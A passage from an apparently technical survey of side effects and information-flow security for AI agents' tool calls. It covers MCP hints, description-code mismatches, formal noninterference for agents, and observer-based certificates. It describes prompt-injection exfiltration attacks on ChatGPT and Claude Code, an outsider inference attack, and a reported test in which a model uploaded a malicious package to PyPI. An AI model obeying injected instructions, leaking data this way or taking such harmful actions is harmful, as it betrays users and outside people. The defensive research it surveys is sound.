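The figures for all tools are accurate, but they reflect one publisher's template more than common practice. Nearly half of the other publishers' tools have no hints. A client that follows the defaults would have to treat all of these as potentially destructive and ask the user about harmless searches as well as deletions. Users who see too many such questions may stop reading them.

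A hint can also be present but uninformative. Suppliers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of all tools, but most of those tools are also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Trofimov and Novikov warn that the presence of a field doesn't show that anyone chose its value. For instance, a supplier may give every tool the same four values. Among servers that offer several tools and use at least one hint, 76.7% gave different combinations of hints to different tools, but on the typical server one combination covered about four-fifths of the tools.

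All these figures concern declarations. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call the tools or examine their code, so the census can't show how many read-only labels are correct. It also covers only servers that anyone could reach over the internet, and servers that run on a user's own machine may differ.

### What the code does

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared what suppliers write about their tools with the code behind them. They looked at each tool's name, inputs and description in ordinary language, not at the four hints. A tool is inconsistent in their sense if

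functions described ≠ functions implemented, or effects produced ⊈ effects described.

The symbol ⊈ means that the tool has at least one effect its description leaves out. This condition is about disclosure, so a tool can have many side effects and still satisfy it. The deletion test would find the same effects whether or not the supplier had described them.

Their program, DCIChecker, first collects the code that a tool uses, following calls up to three levels deep, and lists operations that might have side effects, such as network requests and file writes. It then uses a language model to compare this code with the tool's description. Because models' answers tend to favor the way a question is framed, DCIChecker prompts the model once to check whether the two are consistent and once to check whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it prompts the model to weigh the reasons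 given for each.

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and compared the code with the description for the 17,030 tools that had one. It found 1,907 tools whose description was inconsistent with their code, which is 11.20% of the tools it compared and 9.93% of all the tools. Such tools appeared on 35.00% of the servers, but 183 servers accounted for 60.30% of the cases.

To check the program's accuracy, Shi and colleagues reviewed 200 of the tools it had judged inconsistent and 200 it had passed. They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed cases, and report that the program detected 97.46% of the inconsistent tools. That figure is too high for the full collection, because the sample had equal numbers of flagged and passed tools, while in the full collection the program passed about eight times as many as it flagged. If it missed 5 in every 200 of the tools it passed, it missed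 about 380 in total. It would then have found roughly 83% of the inconsistent tools, and about 13% of all the tools would be inconsistent instead of 11.20%. These estimates are rough because they rest on only five missed cases.

Most of the inconsistencies concerned the tool's purpose, and the most common kind was a description that overstated what the code could do. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools. These included changing stored state, using a lot of resources and sending sensitive data. Shi and colleagues counted each tool only under its main problem, so some tools in the other category may also have undeclared side effects.

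Their examples include several changes that a caller could easily overlook:

- A tool described as saving program code to a file also makes the file executable.
- A tool described as returning the text of a document also leaves a data file on the disk each time.
- A tool described as running database queries "safely" on salary records accepts any database command, including one that changes the records, and saves the result.
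- A tool described as converting PDF files locally uploads them to an outside service.

An agent that sees only the returned text would not notice the extra data file or the upload. The owner of the disk could find the file, and the outside service receives the PDF.

DCIChecker's results also depend on the choice of observer. It treats Python's logging library as harmless and doesn't follow calls into it, and it tells the model to disregard trivial discrepancies. Effects that only an administrator reading the logs would notice are therefore unlikely to count as undeclared. Shi and colleagues also didn't run the tools, so they could miss effects that depend on runtime conditions or happen inside an external service.

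The study shows that trusting a supplier's honesty is not enough, because an honest supplier can still describe a tool wrongly, for example when a programmer changes the code and forgets to update the description. It doesn't follow that 11% of read-only labels are false, since the study covers descriptions instead of hints and Python code instead of tools on remote servers. The census doesn't give an error rate for the labels either.

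Shi and colleagues recommend that developers state in a tool's description which data it changes, where it sends information and when it uses unusually many resources. The supplier of `get_message` could add that the tool may request images from the sender's server. The sender would still learn that the agent had opened the message, but a user who objected could choose a different tool before the first call.

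## Why can a read-only call still be unsafe, and what can be proved about the whole agent?

An agent can do harm by calling a tool that changes no stored data, even if the supplier describes the tool accurately. For example, suppose a tool `fetch(url)` requests a web page and returns its text. If the agent puts the user's account balance into the address, whoever runs the website learns the balance from the request. The returned page may also contain an attacker's instructions, such as a demand to forward the user's invoices, and the language model may follow them as if the user had written them, which is called prompt injection.

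Real attacks have combined the two. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes one on ChatGPT's macOS app, in which text in an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's saved memories. The app then kept loading an invisible image whose address contained the user's conversations, so each request for the image sent them to the attacker's server. In an attack on the coding agent Claude Code, an instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and then `ping` an address that contained them. The `ping` command only checks whether a computer responds, and Claude Code allowed it without human approval, but looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker.

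A test for changes in stored data detects neither flow, and the deletion test isn't enough either. If the observer is the website's owner, every call to `fetch` fails the deletion test, because deleting the call removes a request whether or not the address contained a secret. The deletion test also doesn't detect the returned page's influence, because that influence comes through the return value.

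We therefore need claims about the whole agent. Let run(*s*, *d*) be what happens when the secret data are *s* and the untrusted data are *d*, with the user's request unchanged. The agent keeps its secrets from an outside recipient if, for all *s*, *s*′ and *d*,

view_recipient(run(*s*, *d*)) = view_recipient(run(*s*′, *d*)).

It resists manipulation if, for all *s*, *d* and *d*′,

actions(run(*s*, *d*)) = actions(run(*s*, *d*′)).

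Both are noninterference claims that compare two inputs. Here actions(…) contains only the later calls, or parts of calls, that untrusted data must not influence. It can't contain everything the agent does, because an agent that answers emails has to react to their contents.

### How labels spread

Systems that enforce such claims attach a label, which is a set of marks, to each value. In a simple scheme, the mark U means that untrusted data may have influenced the value, and S means that the value may reveal a secret. The possible labels are then {}, {U}, {S} and {U, S}. When a program combines two values, the result gets every mark that either of them had. For example, if the text of an email is labeled {U} and the account balance is labeled {S}, a summary of both gets {U, S}.

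Each tool has a limit for each argument, and a call may go ahead only if

label of the argument ⊆ limit.

A payment tool could set the limit {S} for the recipient, which blocks any account number from an untrusted email. `fetch` could set the limit {U} for the address, which blocks any address that contains a secret.

Checking only the arguments would miss some leaks. If a program calls `fetch` with a fixed address only when the balance exceeds 1,000, the request itself reveals something about the balance. The system therefore also keeps a program-counter label for the current point in the program. Inside this branch, that label includes S, so the system blocks the call.

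Labels spread quickly through a language model because it processes everything in its conversation together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating the influences of different inputs as an open research problem. The cautious solution is to give everything the model writes all the labels of everything it has read. After the model reads one untrusted email, every tool call it writes in that conversation carries the label U.

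### CaMeL and FIDES

One way to avoid this is to use two models, as the programmer Simon Willison proposed. A privileged model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads the data but can't call tools. Two systems from 2025 combine this separation with labels. In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al.), the privileged model writes a program before any untrusted data arrive. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and applies a policy to each tool. In FIDES (Costa et al.), the planning model works in a loop and can choose its next step after each result. FIDES labels the model's context and checks each call against that label. It can also hide untrusted values from the model behind variables.

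Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, compare what is known about the two systems, though they developed a competing one. FIDES has a noninterference theorem that allows any tools but covers only one fixed agent loop, and its confidentiality guarantee treats the model as deterministic. That guarantee also does not cover secrets that leak through a program's choice of branch, like the balance in the example above. CaMeL is more flexible because its model can write many different programs, but it has no comparable theorem. Its developers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work.

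Garby and colleagues also found a gap in CaMeL's tracking. The principle goes back to work by Fenton in 1974, and a few lines are enough to show it. Let `h` be a secret that is 0 or 1, and let `t` and `l` start out public:

```
t := 1;  l := 1;
if h = 1 then t := 0;
if t = 1 then l := 0
```

Suppose a system marks a variable as secret only when it executes an assignment that depends on a secret.

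| | `h` = 1 | `h` = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| After the second line | `t` is 0 and secret | `t` is 1 and public |
| On the third line | the assignment doesn't run | the assignment runs under a public condition |
| At the end | `l` is 1 and public | `l` is 0 and public |

In both cases `l` ends up equal to `h`, yet the system labels `l` public. When `h` is 1, an observer learns that value from an assignment that did not run, so a system that tracks only executed assignments can't detect the leak.

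A common remedy is to stop the program whenever it tries to change a public variable under a secret condition. Here the program stops at `t := 0` if `h` is 1. Anyone who notices the stop still learns `h`, but one run reveals at most one bit this way. This limit helps only if nobody can repeat the run freely. CaMeL's interpreter sits inside an ordinary retry loop that tracks no labels, and Garby and colleagues point out that repeated attempts could therefore reveal a whole secret bit by bit.

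### Labelled conversations in LLMbda

Their alternative is LLMbda, a small functional language for writing agents, in which every value has a label and so does the conversation with the model. The main commands for managing a conversation are:

- `send` adds a message to the conversation and adds the message's marks to the conversation's label.
- `recv` gets the model's reply, which may be code. The interpreter runs it with the conversation's label as the program-counter label.
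- `fork` runs an expression on a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

A programmer can build a quarantined model from these commands by forking the conversation, clearing the copy, asking a question and keeping only the labelled answer. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architectures, but in LLMbda it is a short library function.

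Garby and colleagues tried this on an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks for a meeting reminder, but an attacker has added text to the relevant email that asks for a cancellation. An agent with a single conversation sent the cancellation, and the outgoing message carried U. In the safer design, the model wrote a program before reading the email. The program used a quarantined model to find the sender's address in the email, then sent a reminder with fixed text. The email tool accepted the message because neither its subject nor its body carried U. But this design protects only the arguments that the tool checks. The recipient's address carried U and the tool set no limit on it, so an attacker could still have redirected the reminder.

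### Noninterference for an agent that answers at random

The main theorem concerns an observer *m* who sees only the values whose labels are within *m*. Two starting points are related, written *x* ~ₘ *y*, if they differ only in what *m* can't see. Model outputs are random, so each starting point determines a probability for each visible result. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish and others stop at a failed check.

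Let μ and ν be the probabilities from two related starting points. They are compatible if there is a function ω such that

μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every visible result *q*, and Σ ω(*q*) ≤ 1.

Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI(*m*), requires any two related starting points to give compatible probabilities. Hidden data may affect whether a run finishes, but any difference in the visible results must be small enough for the unfinished runs to account for it.

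For example, suppose an agent approves or rejects a request and two different secrets give these probabilities:

| Visible result | Secret A | Secret B | Smallest possible ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Reject | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No result | 0.2 | 0.1 | – |

The values of ω add up to 1, so the two are compatible. If secret A led to approval with probability 0.9 and secret B led to rejection with probability 0.9, the values of ω would have to add up to at least 1.8, and the agent would fail.

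The definition also limits how much an observer can learn from the results. Half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and ν is at most the average probability of getting no result. Both quantities are 0.15 in the table. If every run finishes, that probability is zero, so μ and ν must be identical.

Garby and colleagues first tried to compare only the runs that finish, but this definition was wrong because it rejects some programs in which a secret affects only whether the program finishes. For example, a program might flip a fair coin and return the outcome, except that it loops forever on tails if a secret is 1. Among finished runs, heads has probability 1 if the secret is 1 and 1/2 otherwise, so the simpler definition would reject the program. TIPNI accepts it, with ω equal to 1/2 for each outcome.

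The proof that every LLMbda program satisfies TIPNI uses a second way of running programs, which skips a computation as soon as its label shows that *m* can't see it and substitutes a dummy value. This method gives the same probabilities for both starting points, because it never uses the data in which they differ. It also gives each visible result at least the probability it has in a normal run, since skipping a computation can only remove a chance to get stuck. Its probabilities can therefore serve as ω. The proof covers agents that generate and run code, and it doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

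### An exception for untrusted data only

An agent that can never act on untrusted data would be of little use, so LLMbda's `endorse` command can remove U from a value's label. Suppose a quarantined model sorts an email into one of *n* fixed categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. The program can check that the answer is on the list and endorse it. An attacker may influence which category is chosen, an influence of at most log₂ *n* bits, but can't put their own text in the subject line. If untrusted data determines whether `endorse` runs, the result still carries U because of the program-counter label.

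After an endorsement, untrusted data may influence actions that should have been safe from it, so the theorem can no longer promise integrity. Garby and colleagues proved that confidentiality survives. They split each label into an integrity part, which records U, and a confidentiality part, which records S. `endorse` can lower only the integrity part. Their second theorem, called insulated TIPNI, is

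if *m* sees values regardless of their integrity part, then TIPNI(*m*).

Secrets can therefore affect public results only through whether a run finishes, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted data and the program endorses all of it.

They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. They also wrote LLMbda's interpreter in Lean, so the theorems apply to the program that runs the agents, which they believe no one had done before. A third theorem states that this interpreter produces results with exactly the probabilities that the noninterference theorem describes. It assumes that the model's replies are independent draws from a fixed distribution for each conversation. The proof doesn't cover the code that contacts the model over the network.

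### What the theorem's observer doesn't see

The observer in these theorems sees the labelled result and conversation of a finished run. It can't measure time or notice that a run has stopped. It also doesn't see requests as they leave the program, though an outside recipient does, even if the run never finishes. The theorems don't treat the company that operates the language model as an observer, although it receives every conversation, whatever the label.

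Garby and colleagues acknowledge that they assume all data sources are inside the program. In their experiments, the tools were LLMbda functions that read and changed a simulated bank account and file system. A real tool can have effects that its description in the program leaves out. If a programmer describes `get_message` as a function that returns text labelled U, the theorem holds for that description, but the real tool still requests the image from the sender's server. The tool developer also has to label every source correctly and put checks on every sensitive call, since the theorem can't supply a missing label or limit.

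### Results on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent called Randori on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They ran each of the 144 combinations of 16 user tasks and 9 attacks three times on each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. Randori first practices on artificial data, so that errors there don't bring untrusted text into its conversation. It then writes a final program for the real task, and this program may include endorsements.

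The next table covers the two models on which the researchers also ran CaMeL. It shows how many tasks the agents completed when not under attack, with 95% confidence intervals in percentage points.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks on | 75.0% ± 18.9 | 64.6% ± 22.0 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% ± 23.4 | 70.8% ± 21.4 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 37.5% ± 26.6 |

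On a third model, Qwen3.7-plus, Randori also completed 75.0% of the tasks. The figures suggest that Randori keeps most of the usefulness that CaMeL loses when its checks are on. But with only 16 tasks the intervals are wide, and even those for 75.0% and 37.5% overlap. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and less strictly, so the gap doesn't measure only the difference between the two designs. Under attack on MiMo-v2.5, Randori scored 59.5% ± 6.2, worse than the 72.2% ± 7.4 for CaMeL with its checks off.

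Randori resisted all but two of the 1,296 attacked runs. In 97 of the 144 combinations, however, the attack needs a tool call that a sensible plan for the user's task would never contain, so writing the plan before reading any untrusted data is enough to stop the attack. The other 47 combinations test the checks themselves. Both failures were among the 141 runs of these combinations with GPT-5.2, where the reported interval for the share of attacks resisted is 90% to 99.8%.

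In both failures, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the details and paid. Without endorsement, the checks block this attack, but they also block the task when the file is genuine. When there was no attack, removing `endorse` lowered the share of tasks completed on MiMo-v2.5 from 64.6% to 54.2%.

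AgentDojo's attacks are a weak test of enforcement because they rarely work even without it. With its checks off, CaMeL on GPT-5.2 resisted 239 of the 240 attacks in completed runs. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, designed a harder test for their own system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. An agent in ELBA writes Haskell programs, which ELBA runs only if they pass the type checker. Data reach the agent through subagents, and the test made any subagent that read an attacker's instructions treat them as its task. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 2,940 attacks succeeded. The benchmark had scored 29 of them as successes, but the researchers reviewed those runs and found the scores were wrong. Policies also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed under attack,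 from 67–76% to 40–48%.

### When labels block useful work

Critics of labels object that they spread until the agent can do hardly anything. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, explain why. Their label is a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may read the agent's data and *t* is a level of trust. Reading something new combines the labels as

(*R*, *t*) ∧ (*R*′, *t*′) = (*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′)).

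As an agent reads more data, the set of permitted readers can only shrink and the trust level can only fall. Suppose an agent may write to Ann, Bo and Cy, and then reads a file meant only for Ann and Bo. It can no longer write to Cy, even to confirm the time of a meeting, and reading more files won't restore that permission.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, accept much of this drawback in order to check the plan before any tool runs. The model writes a complete plan in a restricted language, and a checker follows the labels through both branches of every condition, including the one that won't run. If any call could break a policy, SPA rejects the whole plan. It doesn't send the error back to the model, because a manipulated model could use it to revise the plan until it passed.

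SPA also keeps labels between requests. An agent might store an invoice on Monday and receive an instruction to pay it on Tuesday. The planning model then sees a description of the stored invoice but not its contents, and the account number still carries its label from Monday. With the checks on, attacks succeeded in 0.0% of cases on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with several requests in a row. When there was no attack, the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of this drop to plans that pass untrusted results to actions that require trusted data, which many legitimate tasks need to do.

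Zhou and colleagues try to keep the labels from spreading. In ELBA, an agent can start a subagent in an isolated computation. The subagent may read untrusted data, and its answer comes back as a sealed, labelled value. The main agent can pass this value to a tool without opening it, and so without becoming untrusted itself. The tool then checks the label. Unlike a quarantined model, the subagent may use tools, provided its label stays within their limits. With policies on, ELBA completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL. But Garby and colleagues, who cite the system under another name, report that it completed 8 of 21 tasks and CaMeL completed 7, so the advantage seems to depend on the version or the model.

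Zhou and colleagues point out that a check can save people work even if it blocks many harmless calls. If it never lets a forbidden call through, a person has to review only the calls it blocks.

APPA gives the agent ways to continue after a refusal. It judges a call by the label the agent would have *after* the call. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step, because the agent's label before the call doesn't yet include the ledger. If the check fails, APPA searches for a permitted way forward:

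- The agent can first complete a required step, if the policy demands one.
- A registered program can remove secrets from the data or establish the label of an unlabelled result.
- A person or another approved authority can allow this exact call, which leaves the agent's label unchanged.
- A temporary copy of the agent can read the data and return only an answer of a fixed form.

Kravchenko and colleagues report that agents completed 64.2% to 91% of their tasks and that no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. They say their guarantee is authorized and audited release, not general noninterference. A manipulated copy can still choose a false answer of the permitted form. The problem in Randori's two failures also arises when an authority approves a payment to the account named in an invoice, because a label records where the account number came from but not whether it is right.

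## Which observer should be used to certify an agent's tool call as safe?

The program that runs an agent's tool calls must decide whether to ask the user before a call, whether to repeat it after a failure, and whether to run it at the same time as another call. A certificate is a statement about a tool that the program can use to make such decisions, whether it rests on a proof, a test or the supplier's word. No single observer suits all of these decisions. A payment that runs twice matters to the person who pays, while opening an email too early may matter only because the sender finds out. A useful certificate therefore covers several observers and describes each precisely enough for someone to carry out the deletion test.

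### What an observer model has to fix

The description has to state who observes, through which interface, for how long, how precisely, and with which other tools.

Specifying an observer means saying what they check as well as who they are. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report about the coding agent Codex, in which a sub-agent had to review code changes without altering anything. It called an image generator, which saved an unrelated picture outside the repository, the project's folder. A developer would find the new file by checking the whole disk, but not by checking only the repository.

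Whether an observer can detect the cache depends on how precise its clock is. Suppose `get_message` returns a cached message in 5 milliseconds and any other message in 200. An observer whose clock shows only whole seconds will rarely notice the difference, but one with a millisecond clock will. For the "read" flag, it matters when the observer looks. If the user marks the message as unread again, only someone who looked in the meantime can tell that the agent opened it. The calling agent can't see the flag at all unless one of its tools returns it.

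Some observers can also provoke the behavior they want to see. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies an outsider who exchanges messages with an agent to obtain someone's private data. In one attack, the outsider fills a shared page with true and invented records about a person and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent refuses to delete some of the records, so the outsider learns that those are the true ones. On real Gmail and Notion services, this attack had a leak rate of 34.7% against an existing defense and 0% against FlowSeal, the researchers' own system. An observer's view therefore has to include the actions an agent noticeably does not take.

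Shim and colleagues also assume that the outsider has no access to the agent's memory or instructions and doesn't analyze patterns in network traffic, and that the tools work as intended. The results apply only under these assumptions. For example, FlowSeal checks every call that writes or shares something, so it would probably not check a mail-reading tool that alerts the sender.

### Seven observers of one call

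The next table shows which observers can notice each of the five side effects of the invented `get_message`, assuming that one supplier runs both the tool and the mailbox.

| Observer | What it can see | Cache | "Read" flag | Access log | Quota | Image request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling agent | the values its calls return, without a clock | no | no | no | yes, once it runs out | no |
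| User | the mailbox in an ordinary mail program | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Another agent on the same account | the values its calls return, with a precise clock | yes | no | no | yes, once it runs out | no |
| Tool's operator | everything on its servers and all traffic from them | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sender | requests that reach her server | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Adversary | what the sender sees; can also ask the agent to read messages and time its replies | yes | no | no | yes, once it runs out | yes |
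| Auditor | the access log, a month later | no | no | yes | no | no |

The call fails the deletion test for all seven observers. It fails for the calling agent only because of the quota, so with an unlimited quota it would pass for that agent but still fail for the others. The user notices one effect and the sender notices another, so testing with only one of them would miss an effect. In this example, a call that passed for the operator would also pass for everyone else in the table, but hardly any remote tool could meet that standard.

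A failed test doesn't always indicate harm. The auditor wants calls to leave a trace, so for her the requirement is reversed:

view_auditor(*h*, *c*, *k*) ≠ view_auditor(*h*, *k*).

*AtomicFaaS* (2026), a design for programs that run on a cloud platform, shows how to record calls when the system may crash. A proxy writes a record of each call before forwarding it and adds the response when it arrives. An auditor who reads the records after a crash may therefore count a call that never took effect, but she won't miss any call that went through the proxy.

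### Which observer matters for which decision

Each decision about a call changes the history by removing, repeating or moving the call. The type of change suggests which law the call should satisfy and for which observer. The matching below is an inference from the definitions, not an established scheme.

| Decision | Law the call should satisfy | Observers for whom it should hold |
|---|---|---|
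| Skip the user's approval | deletion, apart from effects the user has accepted | the user and anyone the user wants to protect or keep uninformed |
| Run in a preview | deletion | everyone outside the preview |
| Retry after a lost answer | repetition, even with other operations in between | whoever would bear the cost of a duplicate |
| Run speculatively | deletion | everyone who could notice, since the agent may never need the call |
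| Run in parallel | swapping | the callers and everyone who shares the resource |

When a user refuses to approve a call, the refusal deletes the call from the history. If that deletion would make no difference to anyone the user cares about, asking for approval does little to prevent unwanted side effects. For `get_message`, the sender is probably the most important observer, because few users mind the flag but some don't want a sender to know they opened a message. However, the deletion test ignores the return value, which a refusal also keeps from the agent. If the returned text may contain secrets or an attacker's instructions, skipping approval also requires a guarantee about the whole agent.

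Speculative calls avoid part of this problem, because the program can discard an unneeded result before the model reads it. But there may be many such calls, so an effect that a user would accept once can become a nuisance. The operator also pays for work that nobody uses.

A preview should make no change that an outside observer could notice, but it should show the person or program reviewing it what the agent tried to do. Tan and colleagues mention a user of the coding tool aider who found that the option for showing proposed changes altered the files, and that adding the dry-run option produced no proposal. ETAS, their programming language for agents, keeps these two views separate. In a dry run, a handler intercepts a request to change the repository and lets the program continue without making the change. The request stays in a summary that the compiler checks against the rules, so a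 program that requests a write before requesting approval breaks the rule even in a dry run.

A preview can have real side effects if the environment it runs in is not isolated. Tan and colleagues also cite a test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but because of a setup mistake it could reach the real internet. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection of Python software, and the package affected outside users.

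When a client retries a call, the relevant observer is often whoever keeps the accounts. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a draft protocol in which a server adds a charge to the amount spent before it returns its response. In a formal model of the protocol, the server can count the charge twice if the response is lost and the client retries without a stable record of the request.

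The same analysis shows why a certificate should name the interface. One checkout protocol's ordinary web interface requires an idempotency key for every operation that changes an order. The MCP version accepts a key but doesn't require it, and the researchers constructed a valid request without one. A certificate that the checkout is safe to retry could therefore be true for the web interface but false for MCP.

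*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can also retry after a timeout by changing the arguments, splitting the request or switching to another tool. The tool can't recognize such a retry because it no longer carries the identifier of the first attempt. Idempotence covers only repetitions of the same call, so the program around the model has to track what the agent is trying to achieve, such as paying a particular invoice. Repeated writes seem to be common. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which leading agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

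Parallel calls need a condition that covers everyone who shares the resource, because calls that are harmless separately can together exceed a joint limit. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and an agent delegates the task to two others. Each stays within its own limit of one item, but together they buy two. The paper proposes that an agent reserve part of the limit before it acts, checking and reserving in one indivisible step. Two mail agents could reserve requests from their shared quota in the same way. If a request times out, its reservation has to stay in place until someone finds out whether the request succeeded.

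### Why outside observers limit undo

Approving a call in advance matters partly because the program can't always undo it afterwards. Phantom compensation, anomaly A8 in Trofimov and Novikov's catalog, shows why. A compensation is an operation meant to cancel an earlier one.

1. An agent sends an offer to a supplier.
2. The supplier acts on it, for example by ordering materials.
3. The agent withdraws the offer, and the withdrawal succeeds.

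No offer is in force at the end, so an observer who sees only the list of open offers can't tell that the agent ever sent one. The supplier has seen both an offer and a withdrawal, and still has the materials. The law *f*; undo ≈ `skip` therefore holds for the first observer but fails for the supplier. It would fail even if she had done nothing, because her view contains everything she has seen so far, and later messages can't remove anything from it.

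The deletion test keeps the later operations fixed, but without the offer the supplier wouldn't have ordered anything. Her order is a reaction to what she saw, much as an agent's next step may be a reaction to a return value. A call that passes the test for an outsider gives her nothing to react to. If a call fails the test, she may respond in ways that nobody can list in a certificate in advance, and her response may affect people who never saw the offer.

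`get_message` has one effect of each kind. Clearing the "read" flag restores the mailbox for a user who hasn't looked at it in the meantime. But no operation can undo the image request, and the sender may already have decided to call because she knows someone opened her message. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) adds that a compensation is a separate operation, which may need permission and can itself fail.

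The remaining option is to control when outsiders can see an effect. Trofimov and Novikov suggest tools that return a price quote without placing an order, or that hold a reservation that expires automatically. Such tools don't help an agent that negotiates for its user, because the agent can learn the other side's reaction only by making an offer. None of the six agent runtimes they reviewed controls the reactions of outsiders, and no MCP hint covers who may see an effect before it is final. A certificate should therefore specify for which observers an undo operation works, instead of labelling the whole call reversible.

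### A new tool can end a certificate

Suppose `get_message` is correctly certified as setting a "read" flag that the calling agent can't notice. The supplier then adds a tool, `recently_opened()`, that lists the messages opened in the past hour. An agent that calls `get_message(17)` and then `recently_opened()` finds message 17 in the list, where it wouldn't be without the first call. The code of `get_message` hasn't changed, but its certificate for the calling agent is now wrong. The method `leak()` exposed the cache of `memoProd` in the same way.

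Adding a tool gives the observer new sequences of calls, just as a richer language adds contexts, so it might invalidate this kind of certificate. Removing a tool never does, provided the other tools keep working as before, because it only takes sequences away. A change in how the agent usually uses its tools doesn't invalidate the certificate either, because the deletion test already covers every sequence of later calls.

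The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol reached a related conclusion, writing that `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. Their concern was data theft, which requires an agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack using a malicious Google Calendar event description, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. Users often combine tools from several suppliers, so the risk depends on all the tools in the session, not on any one server. `recently_opened()` adds a way to learn something, and the tool that runs code adds a way to send information out. In both cases, a certificate for one tool is incomplete without a list of the others.

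Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes an optional subscription that notifies a client when a server's list of tools changes. The client could suspend its certificates until someone has reviewed the new list. But the notification covers only the list, and a supplier can change a tool's code without changing its entry. For example, a mail tool could start forwarding messages to an outside service while keeping the same name and arguments. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* argues that the system must then decide again whether the user's permission covers the tool.

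For tools that run on the user's own machine, a fingerprint of the code would detect such changes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how web browsers use this method to check that a script from another site is still the one the developer approved. A client can't compute a fingerprint for code on a supplier's server, so it has to rely on an expiry date and repeated tests.

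Which effects of a tool call are acceptable depends on the task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user first asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a project and then asks for a summary of the issue. Writing a comment is necessary for the first task and unwanted in the second. It therefore makes sense to keep the certificate, which describes what a tool does to each observer, separate from the policy, which states which of those effects the current task allows.

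### Observers who see too much, and observers nobody listed

One might object that certificates for strong observers are useless. Nearly every remote tool fails the deletion test when the observer is its operator, so the certificate can't help anyone choose among them.

Declassification solved a similar problem for noninterference by listing what a program may reveal. A certificate can list permitted effects in the same way. Let *e* be an imaginary operation that produces the listed effects and does nothing else. The call is then acceptable for observer O if, for every *h* and *k*,

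view_O(*h*, *c*, *k*) = view_O(*h*, *e*, *k*).

If the list is empty, *e* is `skip` and the formula is the ordinary deletion test. For `get_message` and its operator, the list could contain the cache entry, the flag, one log line, one request from the quota, and a request for each remote image at the address given in the message. The certificate then rules out any other effect, such as copying the message to another company. An operator could check this claim even though the tool fails the ordinary test.

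The list has to be specific. If it allowed "requests to outside servers" in general, the tool could put the user's other messages into the address of a request and still pass. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes how such details are lost in practice. A user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly. The system then gives the agent a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks that the credential is valid, but it can't tell from the credential that Bob shouldn't receive the summary.

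Another objection is that any list of observers leaves some out. The supplier of `get_message` might not think of the sender, or of a thief who steals the access log two years later. A certificate that names its observers at least lets a reader notice who is missing, unlike a label such as "read-only". The cautious default is to treat the effect on any unlisted observer as unknown, and to consider that a reason not to run the call automatically.

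Too many checks lead to false alarms. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that many of its false alarms came from calls that only look something up. To reduce them, the researchers sorted the 69 tools of the AgentDojo benchmark by hand, using the tools' descriptions. They classed 44 as local reads, 24 as writes or outward actions, and `get_webpage` separately because its address can carry data out. They let local reads skip the checks on the grounds that an injected read does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something. Someone who sorted the invented `get_message` by its description would probably call it a local read too, and would overlook the sender. The researchers state that their classification applies only to one deployment's set of tools.

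Controlling an interface can also cover unknown observers. If a tool runs in a sandbox without network access, nobody who depends on network traffic can notice the call, so the certificate doesn't have to name them. This is stronger than any list of people, but it works only for channels someone has thought of and can close. An observer who measures a shared processor's speed, for example, could still notice the call. The objection therefore still holds for channels outside the model, which is a reason for a certificate to state its interface and precision as well as the observer's name.

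### Proposals for declaring effects

Several proposals from 2026 would have tools declare more than the four MCP hints. They differ in how much they reveal about the observer.

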